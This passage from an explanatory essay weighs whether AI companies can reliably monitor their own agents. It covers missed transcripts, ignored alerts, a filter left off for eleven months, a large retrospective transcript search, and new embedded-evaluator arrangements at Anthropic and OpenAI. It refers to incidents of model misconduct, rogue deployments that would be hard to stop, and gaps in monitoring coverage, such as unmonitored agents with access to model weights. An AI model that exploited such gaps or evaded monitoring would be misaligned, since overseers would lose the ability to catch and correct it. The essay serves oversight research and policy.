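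Pessimists expect gaps in coverage and ignored alerts to recur however good the intentions. They can point to the missed transcripts, the dismissed flags and eleven months of missing filters at a company that takes the problem seriously. They also expect more capable models to shrink whatever margin exists. METR wrote that harder-to-stop rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", and the AI Security Institute thinks control methods stop working reliably beyond some level of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic can probably fix its lapses if safety mainly requires operational excellence, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that.

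There are also good replies to this view. Anthropic found and disclosed these gaps itself, and none is known to have led to a catastrophe. It could also search its records afterwards on a scale that no network defender could match. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. Simple checks picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each of those transcripts would need about 77 working years. Better models will also improve these searches, so greater capability helps defenders as well as attackers.

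But a Claude model was judging other Claude models, and a search can only find misconduct that its designers thought to look for. The replies also make a stronger case for finding old incidents than for preventing new ones. The security record favours the pessimists on coverage, because nearly every organisation examined closely had gaps, including wealthy ones. The optimists have the better case where harm builds up over many actions, because overseers then need to catch the model only once, and they have powers that no network defender has had.

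### Evaluators inside the companies

If gaps recur, a company needs people who do not share its assumptions to look for them. Victims of network intrusions often learned from outsiders that they had been breached, and British banks rated themselves more highly than their test results suggested. Anthropic's fourth incident was discovered because the company was preparing transcripts for an outsider to read.

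Until recently, outside reviewers of AI companies saw little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with only a report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't find an unmonitored server. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

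Anthropic announced different terms in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

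Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees its agents, and having embedded evaluators monitor them. Such figures can mislead, as dwell time shows. A company that monitors 99% of its agents' activity may still be badly exposed if the other 1% includes the agents with access to model weights. Evaluators with real access could check which activity goes unmonitored.

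They could also repeat the three-week exercise without warning the staff who answer alerts, using methods those staff have not seen. The federal agency's defenders faced no such test after months of working with the red team. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are only weeks old, and there is no evidence yet from either of how quickly a company will act on an evaluator's warning. Evaluators are well placed to find lasting failures, such as a filter that has been off for eleven months, but the company still needs its own staff to answer alerts overnight.
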